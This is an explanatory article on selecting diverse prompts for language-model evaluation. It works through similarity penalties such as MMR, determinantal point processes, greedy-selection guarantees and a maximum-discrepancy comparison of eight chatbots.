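# Selecting Evaluation Prompts for Diversity, So That a Benchmark Shows More Than One Type of Failure

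## Why selecting the most revealing prompts can repeat one failure

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a text input, called a prompt. To test a model, evaluators give it a set of prompts and judge its responses. Prompts cost little to obtain because evaluators can write them, take them from user logs or generate thousands with another model. Judging the responses costs more because a person often has to read each one, and running a large model also costs money. Evaluators therefore often start with a large set of prompts, the candidate pool, and choose from it a much smaller evaluation set that fits their budget.

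In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared eight chatbots in this way. They took 3,000 seed instructions for each of four areas, including coding and mathematical reasoning, enlarged the pool through ten rounds of automatic rewriting, and asked people to judge the answers to a small selection. In *Select Smarter, Not More*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) limited model queries instead of human time by testing competing wordings of an instruction on 20 of about 200 examples.

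Evaluators choose prompts by giving each one a usefulness score for how much it should reveal by itself. Feng and colleagues score an instruction by how much two chatbots' answers to it differ in meaning, reasoning that a large difference is likely to show one of them failing. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, score a prompt by the tested model's predicted error on it. They predict that error with a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the unknown correct answers and often takes less compute to run. Ma and colleagues give an example a high score if the two best candidate wordings are likely to lead to different results on it.

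Ranking prompts by their predicted chance of failure and keeping the top K, where K is the budget, can select many prompts that reveal the same failure. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 prompts and the budget allows 20. The model under test handles numerical dates badly, and 150 prompts in the pool involve them, each with a predicted chance of failure between 0.90 and 0.95. The model also fails on instructions that contain a negation (predicted chance 0.80) and on unit conversions (0.75). The top 20 prompts are all date questions, so the judges find 18 or 19 failures but learn only that the model handles numerical dates badly.

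Ma and colleagues warn that if the two best wordings differ only on date-format questions, selection by score alone picks date examples and leaves out logic and arithmetic. Feng and colleagues write that a plain top-K choice may produce a "homogeneous instruction set" that exposes models to the same type of failure. Both groups offer these remarks as reasons for a remedy, not as measurements. Measurements come from older work on choosing training data and recent work on where failures lie in a pool.

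### Why high scores come in clusters

Selecting the most revealing prompts can repeat one failure partly because evaluators score each prompt separately. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) studied this problem in *BatchBALD* for active learning, the practice of choosing which examples to label for training. A common score in active learning estimates how much information an example's label would provide about the right model parameters. Researchers picked each batch by taking the highest-scoring examples, which maximizes the sum of the individual scores. This sum double-counts information that examples share. If two examples are identical, the second adds almost no information, but the sum still includes its full score.

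Kirsch and colleagues showed this problem with images of handwritten digits. They put three copies of every image into the training pool, added slight noise, and selected ten images at a time. Choosing the images with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random. Scoring the whole batch together, which excludes the overlap between images, still did better than random selection.

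*Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) attributes the error to outdated scores. Selecting the top K examples at once assumes that adding them one at a time, and rescoring the rest after each, would leave the ranking unchanged. In active learning, the ranking changes because the model learns from every new label. During evaluation the model stays fixed, but the evaluator's knowledge changes. After eighteen failed date questions, a nineteenth would add little information, but top-K selection still uses the score it received before the first was asked.

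This would matter less if high scores fell on unrelated prompts. They tend not to, and the reason is easiest to see with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces it, after training that places texts of similar meaning close together. The lists are long (768 numbers in one common model), but one can compare two of them with a single figure, the cosine similarity:

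cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, so the result depends only on direction. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Two questions about the date format of an invoice would score high, while a date question and a request for a poem would score low.

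Some usefulness scores are computed directly from the embedding. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) selects training documents with a score of the form s(x) = w · φ(x) plus a constant, where φ(x) is the embedding of document x and w is a list of learned weights. The scores of two documents differ by w · (φ(x) − φ(x′)), which shrinks toward zero as their embeddings approach each other. A near-duplicate of the highest-scoring document therefore scores almost as high, and the formula has no penalty for repeats.

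Whether similar prompts fail together has to be tested by experiment. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each on the model Qwen 2.5 7B. They then tested the 4,923 prompts that had produced no failure, using a separate run of 150 responses per prompt, and found hidden failures in 16 percent of them. They also ranked these prompts by average cosine similarity to the five most similar prompts with known failures. In the top tenth of that ranking, hidden failures were 2.40 times as common as in the whole group. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the factor was 1.68.

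Failures thus cluster in embedding space, which makes it easier to find more of them but harder to find different ones. The clustering is loose, though. Prompts closest to known failures had 2.40 times the base rate of failure, but more than 60 percent of them produced no failure in 150 attempts.

### What counts as a type of failure

A failure is a response that some judge marks as wrong or harmful. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) represents failure as a function of the model's output that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, an answer key or another model, and judges make mistakes. When Broadwater and Broadwater checked 200 responses, the automated judge and a human agreed on 80 percent of them. A model's responses also vary from one run to the next, so each prompt has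 a probability of failure.

A failure type, which many papers call a "failure mode", is a group of failures that share a cause or pattern. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, define it as a recurring set of failures with a common error mechanism, and they insist that it concerns how the model fails, not what the input is about. Two questions about dates can therefore belong to different failure types, if the model swaps day and month in one and forgets a leap year in the other. A question about train timetables and one about cooking times can belong to the same type, if the model carries minutes into hours wrongly in both.

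The number of failure types a test finds depends on what counts as a new failure, which Li and colleagues allow testers to define in several ways. A tester can fix a list of categories in advance and count a failure as new if its category is still empty. The tester can also repair each problem when it is found and count a later failure as new if the existing repairs would not have prevented it. A third option is to count a failure as new if its embedding is far enough from those of earlier failures. For the 18 failed date questions, a list with one entry for "dates" gives one type. The repair test might give two, if a fix for day and month order leaves the leap years wrong. Under the embedding test, the number depends on the minimum distance the tester chooses.

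### Variety in prompts, in responses and in causes

"Diverse" can describe the wording or topics of the prompts, the model's responses, or the causes of its failures. A set of prompts can easily be diverse in one of these senses but not another. Twenty date questions can produce twenty different wrong dates because of one mistake. Twenty prompts on different subjects can all fail because the model ignores the word "not" in each of them. Word-for-word identical refusals may have different causes.

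Most evaluators who select for diversity measure how varied the prompts are and hope that the causes of failure will vary too. They have little choice if they select prompts before running the model, because they can compute a prompt's embedding in advance but can identify the cause of a failure only after examining the response. For language models, the evidence that varied prompts reveal varied causes is mixed, and software-testing researchers have long disputed a similar idea.

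Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, recorded how between 8 and 14 models did on every prompt of four benchmarks. They tested whether prompts with similar embeddings also had similar patterns of success and failure across models. They found this on a benchmark of news summaries, but found no strong evidence of it on the other three. One of those three, a test of logical inference called ANLI, includes notes in which people explain why a model got an item wrong. Prompts with similar notes did tend to have similar results. In some of the notes, people wrote in effect that the model could not do arithmetic, a weakness that can appear in prompts on any topic.

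Ailem and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the ANLI result. The makers of the benchmark had worked hard to vary the prompts, so perhaps too little similarity remained to detect. The result still fits poorly with the clustering that Broadwater and Broadwater found. This may be because AIRBench sorts its prompts by kind of risk, and the subject of a risky request has much to do with whether a model complies, while the subject of a reasoning test is often incidental.

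Huang and colleagues sort failures after the fact. They argue that embeddings of the prompt alone group failures by topic and mix distinct errors within a topic, so they add a description of the error to the text before embedding it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a looser parallel. It reports on attempts to generate several versions of a program that do not all fail on the same inputs. Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt had a negligible effect. But those prompts all requested the same program, whereas evaluation prompts request different things.

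In selecting training data, Fan and Jaggi tried a similarity penalty, which lowers a document's score if it resembles documents already chosen. The share of the collection that the model saw at least once rose to 60 percent, but the model's error on the target tasks did not improve.

### What the evaluation set is for

An evaluator may want to find many types of failure, to rank several models, or to estimate how often one model fails. A set of prompts that is good for one of these goals can be bad for another.

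Selecting the most revealing prompts inflates the estimated failure rate. If the model in the date example fails on 400 of the 10,000 prompts in the pool, its failure rate is 4 percent. Twenty prompts drawn at random would contain about one failure, which gives a crude estimate but one that is right on average. The top 20 contain 18 or 19 failures, which would put the rate at 90 percent or more. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes a similar point about test sets built from items that some model got wrong, calling absolute scores on them "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

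Statisticians can correct milder cases by reweighting the results. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) samples likely failures more often than other inputs, then divides each result by the input's probability of selection, so that inputs with a high chance of selection count for less. Berrada and colleagues apply a related correction to language models, and typically cut the estimation error by 25 to 50 percent compared with random sampling. These corrections require every prompt that could reveal a failure to have some chance of selection. A strict top-K rule gives most prompts no chance, and reweighting cannot account for prompts that are never selected.

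An accurate estimate of the failure rate can leave many failing prompts undiscovered. In the Qwen experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, the failure rate was 7.50 percent with five responses per prompt and 7.54 percent with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

Ranking models requires prompts on which their results differ, so a prompt that every model fails is useless for ranking, though valuable for collecting failures. The theory in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) is that tasks with a pass rate near 50 percent separate systems best, and that a subset of tasks can reproduce the systems' ranking without reproducing their scores.

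Selecting for variety can also distort a ranking. Ailem and colleagues rebuilt ANLI from a single prompt by adding, at each step, the prompt farthest on average from those already in the set. Over the first 400 prompts, every model performed at about the level of chance, so strong and weak models looked alike, while a set that grew at random tracked the full scores. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) describes subsets of mutually dissimilar prompts that produced very similar model rankings. On one benchmark, those rankings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking on the full set, where 1 would mean identical. An evaluator who compared the subsets only with one another would have missed this difference.

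When the goal is to find failure types, what matters is how many distinct types the judges see before the budget runs out, and perhaps also whether users would ever encounter them. The average score and the order of the models don't matter for this purpose. Li and colleagues include the second condition in their goal, which is to bound the probability that the next output in real use contains a type of failure that testing has not yet found. A set of strange prompts could reveal a dozen new types but barely lower that probability if users never write such prompts.

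Ordinary benchmark prompts can also differ from what real users write. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A model that passes every prompt in such a set may still fail often in use, because the result puts no upper limit on its failure rate for other kinds of prompts.

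## How a similarity penalty changes the selection: a worked example

The usual remedy for a repetitive evaluation set is a similarity penalty, which Fan and Jaggi tried on training data. Write u(x) for the usefulness score of prompt x, S for the set chosen so far, and sim(x, S) for the similarity of x to that set, most often the highest cosine similarity between x and any one member of S. The evaluator adds to S the prompt that maximizes

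u(x) − λ · sim(x, S)

and repeats this step until the budget runs out. The trade-off weight λ sets how much diversity counts. With λ = 0 the rule returns the top K prompts by score. Whatever the weight, the first pick is the prompt with the highest score, because S is still empty. Feng and colleagues choose their instructions with a rule of this form.

Greedy selection picks one prompt at a time, always the best next one. The alternative is to compare whole sets, but a pool of 10,000 prompts contains about 4 × 10^61 different sets of 20. Greedy selection needs about 200,000 similarity calculations for the same pool, because after each pick the program compares the remaining prompts only with the one just picked.

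### Its origin in document retrieval

The rule comes from research on search engines. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to stop search results from repeating one another. Their criterion, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks the document with the highest value of

λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity

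where similarity means similarity to the closest document already picked. In this formula λ lies between 0 and 1 and runs the other way, so that 1 means relevance alone. Dividing the expression by λ leaves the order of the documents unchanged and gives relevance − ((1 − λ)/λ) · similarity. An MMR weight of 0.7 therefore equals a penalty weight of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. MMR weights of 0.5 and 0.3 equal penalty weights of 1 and 2.33. Anyone who copies a value of λ from a paper has to check which form the paper uses.

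Carbonell and Goldstein advised searchers to survey a subject with an MMR weight such as 0.3, then reword the query and search again at about 0.7. They had little evidence for this advice. In a pilot study with five undergraduates, four chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task. When Carbonell and Goldstein used MMR to summarize single documents, precision did not differ significantly between weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. They saw the clearest benefit when summarizing several news stories together, which repeat a lot of background.

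MMR also started from documents that had already passed a relevance threshold, so it could not select an irrelevant document just for being different. An evaluator who applies the penalty to a whole pool of prompts, without first filtering for relevance, loses that protection.

### Six prompts and three places

Suppose we can select three prompts from a pool of six. The poetry prompts P1, P2 and P3 have usefulness scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.9. A coding prompt, C, scores 0.70 and an arithmetic prompt, M, scores 0.60. Prompts on different topics have a similarity of 0.3. The sixth prompt, X, is a garbled string of characters that scores 0.20 and has a similarity of 0 to every other prompt.

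P1 comes first. With the highest similarity as the penalty, the main candidates for second place then have these adjusted scores:

- P2: 0.88 − 0.9λ
- C: 0.70 − 0.3λ
- M: 0.60 − 0.3λ
- X: 0.20

P2 beats C if 0.18 is greater than 0.6λ, so λ must be below 0.3. Above 0.3, C takes second place until λ reaches 1.667, where C's adjusted score falls below X's 0.20.

If P2 is chosen second, the third choice is between P3 and C. P3 scores 0.86 − 0.9λ, so it is chosen if λ is below 0.267. If C is chosen second, the third choice is between P2 and M. P2 is chosen if 0.28 is greater than 0.6λ, which means λ is below 0.467. M scores higher than X if 0.40 is greater than 0.3λ, which means λ is below 1.333.

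| λ | Picks, in order |
|---|---|
| below 0.267 | P1, P2, P3 |
| 0.267 to 0.3 | P1, P2, C |
| 0.3 to 0.467 | P1, C, P2 |
| 0.467 to 1.333 | P1, C, M |
| 1.333 to 1.667 | P1, C, X |
| above 1.667 | P1, X, C |

The selection changes in jumps as λ increases. Going from 1.3 to 1.4 replaces the arithmetic prompt with gibberish, but λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 give the same three prompts, so an evaluator who tries only those two values might conclude that the weight hardly matters. Carbonell and Goldstein's two recommended weights fall on either side of the useful range, since 0.7 keeps a second poetry prompt and 0.3 selects X second.

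X can be selected without becoming any more useful, because its adjusted score stays at 0.20 while the penalty lowers the others' scores. This problem gets worse as the selected set grows and uses up the topics in the pool. At λ = 1, the first three picks are P1, C and M, as we would want. If the budget allows a fourth, P2's adjusted score is 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02, so X is picked instead. λ has to stay below 0.756 to keep X out of fourth place. If λ grows without limit, scores stop mattering after the first pick and the rule becomes the greedy form of k-center selection, which always takes the prompt farthest from those already chosen.

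Search systems show the same drift with real documents. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that fetch documents for a language model to read before it answers. One test question required two encyclopedia articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Ranking by relevance alone returned the honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR with a weight of 0.5, equivalent to λ = 1, removed the repetition but still missed "George V". It kept the 1925 list and added articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath.

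Over many such questions, Brouillette and colleagues found that diversifying usually lowered relevance and coverage when the pool held few near-duplicates. It helped when near-duplicates filled much of the top results and a question required several pieces of evidence. They therefore diversify only when they estimate, from the embeddings, that the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question requires. They note that popular software offers MMR as a single switch with no guidance on when to use it. An evaluator can make a similar check by reading the top K prompts before adding any penalty. If those prompts already cover different topics, a penalty mostly lowers the usefulness of the selected prompts.

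### Highest, average or total similarity

Some rules subtract the average similarity to the chosen prompts instead of the highest. With one prompt in S the two are equal, so the second pick is the same, but the third can differ. After P1 and C are chosen, P2's highest similarity to the set is 0.9, while its average is 0.6, the mean of 0.9 and 0.3. P2's adjusted score is then 0.88 − 0.6λ, against 0.60 − 0.3λ for M, so M scores higher only when λ is above 0.933. X still replaces M at 1.333, because M is equally similar to P1 and C and its average equals its highest similarity. The range of λ that selects one prompt from each real topic therefore shrinks from 0.467–1.333 to 0.933–1.333, less than half its former width.

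Near-duplicates become harder to detect from average similarity as the set grows. If S holds P1 and nineteen prompts on other topics, the average similarity of P2 to the set is 0.33, barely more than the 0.3 of a prompt on a new topic, even though P2's highest similarity to any prompt in the set is still 0.9.

A third option is to add up a prompt's similarities to all the prompts already chosen. Lin and Bilmes (2010), in *Multi-document Summarization via Budgeted Maximization of Submodular Functions*, chose sentences for news summaries with a penalty summed over all pairs of chosen sentences. In the six-prompt pool, a summed penalty puts M in third place for λ between 0.467 and 0.667. Above that, X takes third place because M is penalized for its similarity to both P1 and C. The total also grows with every pick, so a fixed λ penalizes later prompts more heavily. At the twentieth pick, a prompt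 with a similarity of 0.3 to each of the nineteen already chosen receives a penalty of 5.7λ.

### Why a weight does not carry over to another task

λ is an exchange rate between two scales, and it means nothing without them. If the evaluator in the example writes the scores as percentages, from 90 down to 20, every boundary in the table rises a hundredfold and λ = 1 selects three poetry prompts. A different embedding model has a similar effect. Suppose it gives poetry prompts a similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.65 to prompts on other topics. C then overtakes P2 at 0.18/0.15, or λ = 1.2, instead of 0.3. Only the gap between the two similarities counts, because a constant added to all of them lowers every candidate equally.

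Even small changes to a score alter the weight's effect. *Inspicio* (2026), a system that looks up word senses for texts in historical languages, uses an MMR weight of 0.8, equal to λ = 0.25. But it first multiplies a sense's score by 1.8 if two separate searches both found it. Between two senses that received this boost, the penalty is equivalent to λ = 0.14 on the original scores. Lin and Bilmes tuned their λ to 4, for sentences whose usefulness was their summed similarity to the rest of the collection. In the six-prompt pool, a weight of 4 would make X the second pick.

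One can standardize the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) does this to compare search methods whose scores are on incompatible scales, since some are word-match totals with no upper limit and others are cosines or probabilities. However, standardized scores depend on the whole pool, including prompts that nobody would select. The six scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.244, which falls to 0.118 without X. A penalty weight of 2 on standardized scores therefore acts like 0.49 on the original scores if X is in the pool, and like 0.24 if it is not. Adding X changes the result from three poetry prompts to one prompt on each topic, even though X is a junk prompt that is never selected.

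One derivation gives the weight a meaning. Lim, Sanner and Guo (2016), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k...*, assumed that a searcher wants at least n documents about one subtopic, but the system does not know which one. If each document covers a single subtopic, the best greedy rule is approximately MMR with a weight of n/(n + 1), which equals a penalty weight λ of 1/n. A searcher who needs one relevant document should use λ = 1, and one who needs four should use 0.25. For an evaluator, n would be the number of examples wanted of whichever failure type turns out to matter. In the six-prompt pool, these weights give sensible answers, with one prompt per topic at λ = 1 and three on poetry at 0.25.

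That agreement is partly luck, because relevance and similarity in the derivation are probabilities from one model, and a failure score and a cosine are not probabilities of that kind. The formula also assumes that the list already holds about n relevant documents. If it holds m, the weight is (m − n + 1)/n, which rises with m. So even with probabilities from one model, the derivation supports a λ that changes during selection.

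### Hard thresholds and determinants

A simpler rule replaces λ with a similarity threshold. The evaluator goes through the prompts from highest score to lowest and skips any whose similarity to one already chosen exceeds the threshold. In the six-prompt pool, any threshold from 0.3 up to just under 0.9 gives P1, C and M. Only the order of the scores matters now, not their scale, and X cannot overtake M however much the evaluator cares about diversity.

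The threshold rule's selection can also change abruptly as the threshold changes. At 0.95, it admits all three poetry prompts. At 0.2, it admits P1, rejects C and M, admits X, and then runs out of candidates with one place unfilled. At 0.5, a fourth pick would also be X, because the rule excludes P2 and P3 outright. The additive penalty can still select a very useful prompt that is similar to one already chosen.

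A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that favors sets whose members differ. It multiplies usefulness by diversity. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) used a DPP to choose sentences for summaries, and *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) includes DPPs among the methods it compares for choosing benchmark prompts.

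To see how it works, draw each prompt as an arrow whose length is its usefulness score, with an angle between two arrows whose cosine is their similarity. Two arrows span a parallelogram and three span a slanted box. The determinant, a single number computed from the table of scores and similarities, equals the square of that area or volume. Long arrows at wide angles enclose a lot of space, while two arrows that nearly coincide enclose a sliver. For two prompts with scores a and b and similarity s, the determinant is

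a² · b² · (1 − s²)

For P1 and P2 this gives 0.81 × 0.774 × 0.19, or 0.119. For P1 and C it gives 0.81 × 0.49 × 0.91, or 0.361, so C is the better partner for P1. For P1 and X the last factor is 1, its maximum, but X's score contributes a factor of only 0.04, so the product is 0.032. X therefore ranks last here, whereas a large enough λ in the additive penalty ranks it ahead of everything else.

Among sets of three, P1, C and M have the largest determinant, 0.112. Replacing M with P2 lowers it to 0.053. P1, C and X reach only 0.014, about the same as the three poetry prompts. The DPP selects P2 rather than X as the fourth prompt. Multiplying by usefulness therefore keeps out a prompt whose only merit is being unlike the others, provided its usefulness score is very low.

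The formula has no λ, but the spread of the scores still controls the trade-off. If the evaluator squares every score before computing the determinants, P2 narrowly beats M for third place. Kulesza and Taskar also had a number to tune. They added a constant feature to every sentence, which made all sentences look more alike and strengthened the preference for variety.

Kulesza and Taskar also ran MMR and a DPP on the same sentence scores and measured how much each summary's words overlapped with human-written summaries. MMR, with its weight tuned on separate data, scored 36.0 out of 100, and the DPP scored 37.5. A DPP with scores trained for the task reached 38.3. The gains are modest, and overlap with a human summary is very different from the number of failure types found, but comparing MMR with the first DPP isolates the effect of the selection rule.

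### Diminishing returns and what greedy selection guarantees

An early pick can make later picks worse. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) raise this objection to MMR in *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering*, and they also object that its weight must be tuned by hand. Suppose prompt A scores 0.90, and prompts B and D score 0.85 each. A has a similarity of 0.6 to both B and D, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. With λ = 1 and two places to fill, greedy selection takes A and then B, for a total of 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.6 = 1.15. B and D together would total 1.70.

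Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value if the objective is submodular, monotone and never negative. A submodular objective has diminishing returns, so adding a prompt to a set never raises the total by more than adding it to only part of that set would. For example, a date question adds less to a test that already has one. A monotone objective never falls when a prompt is added.

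If the current set scores below the best set of K prompts, adding all K of those prompts would close the gap. By diminishing returns, their separate gains sum to at least the gap, so one of them would close at least 1/K of it. The greedy pick does at least as well, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/K of the gap. After K picks, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the best value, which is always below 1/e, or about 0.37. The argument fails if adding the best set to the current one can lower the total, which can happen with a similarity penalty.

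With the summed penalty at λ = 1, P1 alone is worth 0.90, but P1 and P2 together are worth 0.90 + 0.88 − 0.90 = 0.88. Adding a prompt can therefore lower the total, so the objective is not monotone, although it still has diminishing returns. Mualem and Feldman (2022) explain in *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* that greedy selection has no fixed guarantee for such objectives, but that its guarantee shrinks gradually as the objective becomes less monotone. If a set always keeps at least a fraction m of its value when other items are added, greedy selection reaches at least m(1 − 1/e) of the best value. A randomized version, which picks at random among the K best candidates at each step, reaches at least 1/e of the best value even when m is 0. Neither result applies here at λ = 1, because both require an objective that is never negative and the three poetry prompts are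 worth −0.06.

The highest-similarity penalty gives a sensible selection procedure, but in general the procedure does not maximize any fixed objective, because the total penalty depends on the order of the picks. Take three prompts E, F and G, with similarities of 0.9 between E and F, 0.5 between E and G, and 0.3 between F and G. In the order E, F, G, the penalties add up to 0.9 + 0.5, or 1.4. In the order F, G, E, they add up to 0.3 + 0.9, or 1.2. *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* (Lin and Bilmes, 2011) proves that any objective whose gains match the MMR formula has diminishing returns but is not monotone, so the guarantee does not apply even when such an objective exists.

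An average penalty does not even have diminishing returns. When C joins P1, P2's average similarity to the set falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so P2's score rises as the set grows. A hard threshold has no guarantee either, because one prompt can exclude many others that would have been acceptable together. *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* notes that greedy methods for DPPs have a guarantee only in a special monotone case. Yao and colleagues point out that facility location, which adds up every pool prompt's similarity to its nearest chosen prompt, is monotone and has the full guarantee.

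Some designers accept a partial guarantee. *MiA-Signature* (2026), a method for choosing summaries of parts of a long text, has a diversity term that violates the conditions for the 63 percent bound, so the bound covers only the relevance and coverage terms. The diversity term mainly breaks ties.

In practice, greedy selection often does much better than its worst case. In 2010, Lin and Bilmes computed the highest possible objective value for summaries of 58 collections of news articles, and their greedy method reached over 90 percent of it on average. For one collection of 182 sentences, the exact calculation took about 17 hours, while the greedy method took less than a hundredth of a second. They also found that a higher objective value did not always mean a better summary. An evaluator has more reason to worry about whether the score and the similarity measure track distinct failures than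 about gaining the last few percent of the objective.

In 2011 Lin and Bilmes proposed to restore the guarantee by rewarding variety instead of penalizing repetition. Their method sorts the items into clusters, totals the scores of the chosen items in each cluster, and adds up the square roots of these totals. Each further item from a cluster then adds less, but never a negative amount. If the six prompts form four clusters, with X in one of its own, this reward alone first selects P1, C and M. For the fourth pick, X would add √0.20, or 0.45, and P2 would add √1.78 − √0.90, or 0.39, so the garbled prompt is still selected before a second poetry prompt.

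## Comparing chatbots on ten prompts per pair: the maximum discrepancy method

Feng and colleagues use the penalty rule in almost its plainest form. To compare two chatbots, they search the candidate pool for the prompt x with the lowest value of

sim(response of chatbot 1, response of chatbot 2) + λ · sim(x, S)

where S is the set of prompts already chosen for those two chatbots. A low similarity between the responses counts as high usefulness, so the rule looks for a minimum and the penalty has a plus sign.

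Both similarities are cosines between embeddings from the same OpenAI model, but they may not vary by the same amount. Two responses to one prompt share a subject, so their similarity may stay within a narrow range, while the similarity between two prompts can vary more. At λ = 1, the selection could then depend mostly on the penalty, even though the two terms have equal weight.

Disagreement is an attractive measure of a prompt's usefulness because it requires no answer key. Two conflicting answers to an arithmetic question cannot both be right, so a person who reads them will find at least one failure. Feng and colleagues describe this as an attempt to falsify each model and consider a model better if counterexamples to it are harder to find.

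### From image quality to language

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli, who proposed a "maximum differentiation competition" in 2008 for comparing computational models of perception. Kede Ma and others applied it in 2016 to programs that predict how good an image looks to people. Feng and colleagues also cite differential testing, an older practice from software engineering that William McKeeman described in 1998. Testers give the same input to several programs that should do the same job, and investigate whenever the outputs differ.

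Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to image classifiers in *I Am Going MAD*, under the name "maximum discrepancy competition". They compared eleven classifiers by searching a large collection of unlabeled images for those on which two classifiers disagreed most, and asked people to label only those. They measured disagreement by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, so predictions of two different dog breeds count as a smaller disagreement than predictions of a dog and a truck. In 2021 Jiebin Yan and others used the same approach to find failures in semantic segmentation, the task of dividing an image into labeled regions.

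The method's logic applies less well to language models than to image classifiers. If two classifiers give the same photograph unrelated labels, at least one is usually wrong, but two chatbots can answer the same request with entirely different poems that may both be good.

### Eight chatbots and 280 comparisons per scenario

Feng and colleagues tested scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding, with 30,000 generated prompts for each. They had GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro write the prompts by rewriting questions from existing benchmarks, so that no single model would shape the whole pool. However, all three models also competed. GPT-4-Turbo finished first overall, Gemini-Pro second and GPT-3.5-Turbo fourth. The design cannot rule out that models do better on prompts of the kind they write themselves.

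Each of the eight chatbots answered every prompt, which produced 240,000 responses per scenario. Eight chatbots form 28 pairs, so the program had to compare 840,000 pairs of responses. People compared responses to only ten prompts for each pair of chatbots, or 280 comparisons per scenario. This number does not depend on the size of the prompt pool, but adding a ninth chatbot would require 80 more comparisons. The method reduces human judging but not computation, so an evaluator whose main expense is running the model would gain little from it.

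Thirteen graduate students in computer science read the responses side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Feng and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. After each comparison a model's rating changes by

4 × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings. Between equally rated models it is 0.5, so the winner gains two points and the loser drops two. A model that beats a much stronger rival gains almost four. Because the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, Feng and colleagues resampled the results 1,000 times and averaged the ratings.

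GPT-4-Turbo ranked first overall and Vicuna-13B last. All eight chatbots had appeared by early 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the ranking is out of date.

### What the penalty changed

To show the effect of the penalty, Feng and colleagues listed ten writing prompts selected without it and ten selected with it. Four of the ten selected without it were about poetry: a villanelle, a Shakespearean sonnet, sonnets about various cuisines, and haikus about forms of transport. Of these four, only the villanelle was also selected with the penalty.

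Five prompts appear in both lists, including the top pick, which no penalty can affect. It is a question about driverless cars. The penalty removed the three poetry prompts, a dialogue for a historical novella, and a short story set in a rainforest. It replaced them with a mascot for an environmental campaign, a program for a school science fair, an essay on economic theories, a book recommendation for a children's library, and an outline of recent milestones for AI in healthcare. The second list is more varied.

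Feng and colleagues believe that such variety helps find more types of failure. However, the lists include only the prompts, not which chatbot did worse on each or why. Four poetry prompts could reveal four different failures. For example, one chatbot might ignore the villanelle's rhyme scheme, and another might miscount the syllables of a haiku.

Different prompts can also expose the same failure. Feng and colleagues observed that judges in the writing scenario tended to prefer longer and more detailed responses. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 455 words on average, and ChatGLM3-6B, which came last in writing, wrote 221. A chatbot that is too brief could lose on the mascot, science fair and economics essay prompts for the same reason, so ten different tasks could expose only one type of failure.

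Other selection rules produced much more repetition. One rule chooses prompts by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is computed from the probabilities that the models assign to pieces of text. Nine of the ten writing prompts it chose asked for poetry. Another rule, based on a related measure called cross-entropy, favored prompts that asked for long essays and stories. Two of its ten prompts were near-duplicates, both asking for four pieces of at least 300 words each on how technology affects teaching methods. A pool of prompts made by repeated rewriting is likely to contain many such pairs.

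The nine poetry prompts are weak evidence about the value of a similarity penalty, because the KL rule also uses a different usefulness score. Response disagreement without a penalty produced only four poetry prompts. If the lists are comparable, changing the score removed five poetry prompts and adding the penalty removed three.

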